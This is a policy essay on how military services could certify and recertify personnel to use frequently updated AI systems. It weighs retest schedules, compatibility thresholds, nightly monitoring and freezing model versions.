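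By a rough estimate, certifying officers on one version of a language model could take longer than the developer takes to release the next. Suppose a service wants to certify officers to use a model for summarizing one kind of intelligence report. Testing 20 conditions with 300 trials each produces 6,000 summaries. If a qualified judge needs five minutes for each, judging them takes 500 hours, or two and a half weeks for five judges. Writing and trying out the questions might take two more weeks, and teaching and testing the officers another two. The total is six and a half weeks, even if nothing goes wrong. Google released Gemini Flash versions 3.5 to 3.8 within three and a half months, or roughly one every five weeks. At that pace, officers would pass their test on one version a week or two after its successor came out.

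The number of users is also a problem. GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for commercial models, has had more than 1.7 million users, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Rolls Out Secure Commercial AI Capabilities on GenAI.Mil*. Giving each of them a one-hour test would take about 850 working years per version. Most presumably use it for paperwork and need no certificate, but somebody would have to identify those who do need one.

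In practice, testers may have longer than 30 days. The military version of ChatGPT was planned for early July, according to *OpenAI's ChatGPT to debut on GenAI.mil in 'early July'* (Kelley and Konkel, 2026), but arrived on August 31. In an older case, described in Forecast International's *The U.S. DoD's AI Acceleration Strategy* (2026), Microsoft took 18 months to make GPT-4 available on its Top Secret cloud. Both were first installations, and swapping one version for the next should be quicker. Vendors could also let testers start before the public release.

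Kane and Chaudhry argue that rushing the evaluation is self-defeating, because operators learn to distrust a model when nobody has established where it fails, and then work around it. That is plausible, though trusting the model too much would be more dangerous. The 30-day rule and certification are compatible if a model can be deployed for some tasks before it is approved for others. A service could offer the new model for drafting emails on day 30 and keep the old one for certified tasks until the tests are done.

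### Ways to keep a certificate current

The table compares five policies for an invented squadron of 40 pilots whose recognizer gets eight updates a year. A full retest takes each pilot four hours, and a short test of what changed takes 20 minutes.

| Policy | Pilot-hours a year | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Full retest once a year | 160 | Updates between tests |
| Full retest after every update | 1,280 | Forgetting between updates |
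| Full retest after large updates only (two of the eight) | 320 | Small changes that add up |
| Short test after every update | 107 | Forgotten limits that didn't change |
| Frozen version, full retest once a year | 160 | Benefits of newer versions |

An expiry date is the easiest rule to administer, and different parts of a certificate can expire at different times. The part covering rare and dangerous limits might expire after four months, and the rest after a year. Examiners should give the test before any refresher, so that it measures what people still remember.

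Retesting after large changes requires a definition of "large". A counter-drone memo that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed in September 2026 sets such a threshold for equipment. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, services may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a "material change" creates new risk. People could be retested when the compatibility score is below 0.95 in any condition that matters to the mission, or when any condition crosses the capability boundary.

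Such a trigger needs many trials, because a score of 81 out of 90 has a 95 percent confidence interval of 82 to 95 percent. Some differences will also be noise. When Chen, Zaharia and Zou repeated the same questions on the same model version, its answers differed 2.8 percent of the time in one case and 7.0 percent in another. Testers should also compare each new version with the one named on the certificate, rather than with the version just before it. If a system is updated eight times in a year, and each update keeps 98 percent of the previous version's successes and never restores a lost one, only about 85 percent of the original successes remain at the end of the year.

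Short tests save time only for the pilots, since testers still have to rerun everything to find out what changed. A good short test also includes a few conditions in which the system's performance stayed the same, because a pilot who hears that the new version handles trees may assume that it handles camouflage netting as well.

Monitoring can run alongside any of these policies. A service can send the system a fixed set of test cases every night and record how often crews accept its output. If an update makes the recognizer unreliable over sand, crews who still rely on it there as much as before haven't learned about the change. Checking whether outputs were right takes the most work. If a language model's error rate on some type of document rises from 5 to 10 percent, someone has to check about 185 outputs for an 80 percent chance of detecting the increase. Monitoring in the field may also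 miss problems, and it finds them only after crews have encountered them.

Freezing the version keeps both the answer key and the pilot's mental model accurate. Services can base a freeze on the White House memorandum of June 2026, which directs agencies to ensure that no company can materially modify an AI system that troops depend on unless the government knows and approves. But crews then go without improvements, and an enemy has more time to learn the old version's weaknesses.

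A version number may not guarantee that a vendor-hosted model stays the same. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reports that a dated version of GPT-4o gave opposite results on an identical test in May and June 2026, with eight runs each month. The researchers infer an unannounced update, though a single case is weak evidence. A military service that runs the model on its own computers can remove the doubt by checking that the model file hasn't changed.

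Going back to an old version is also a change. In Yu and colleagues' tests, moving from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 broke 6.7 percent of judgments, and moving back broke 21.8 percent. Mixing versions also has problems. Sheng and Lu sent the riskiest tenth of requests to the old model, but only one of the three examples they highlight showed a clear net gain. An operator who didn't know which version had answered would also have to keep two sets of limits in mind.

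### Whether users can ever keep up

A skeptic could call all of this futile. If crews take six weeks to learn a system's limits and a new version arrives every five, their beliefs will always be about a version they no longer use. Certificates would then give false confidence, and the money would be better spent on improving displays.

Buyers have some control over how disruptive an update is. Bansal and colleagues found that ordinary training methods don't produce compatible updates, so they proposed one that penalizes new errors on cases the old version got right. Raising the penalty makes an update more compatible but usually lowers its accuracy somewhat. A service could write a minimum score for each important condition into its contracts.

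Better displays can also make a mental model last longer. If the screen turns gray wherever the recognizer is unreliable, the pilot only has to know that gray means "search by eye". Engineers can then update the gray areas with each version without changing her rule. This works only for limits that the engineers know about and the software can detect, so she would still need to know which limits the gray areas leave out.

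Others would teach habits, such as checking the version number and treating untested uses as unknown, instead of the limits of each version. Those habits would still apply after any update. But there is little evidence that general knowledge of AI improves decisions, so a service would have to test whether people apply the habits under pressure.

The skeptic is probably right about a general-purpose chatbot that changes every few weeks and that people use for all kinds of tasks. The argument is much weaker for a recognizer, or for a system used for one narrow staff task, if the service controls which version is in use. The commander can then decide when crews switch, and should avoid switching in the week before an operation, when crews have no time to unlearn the old version's limits.
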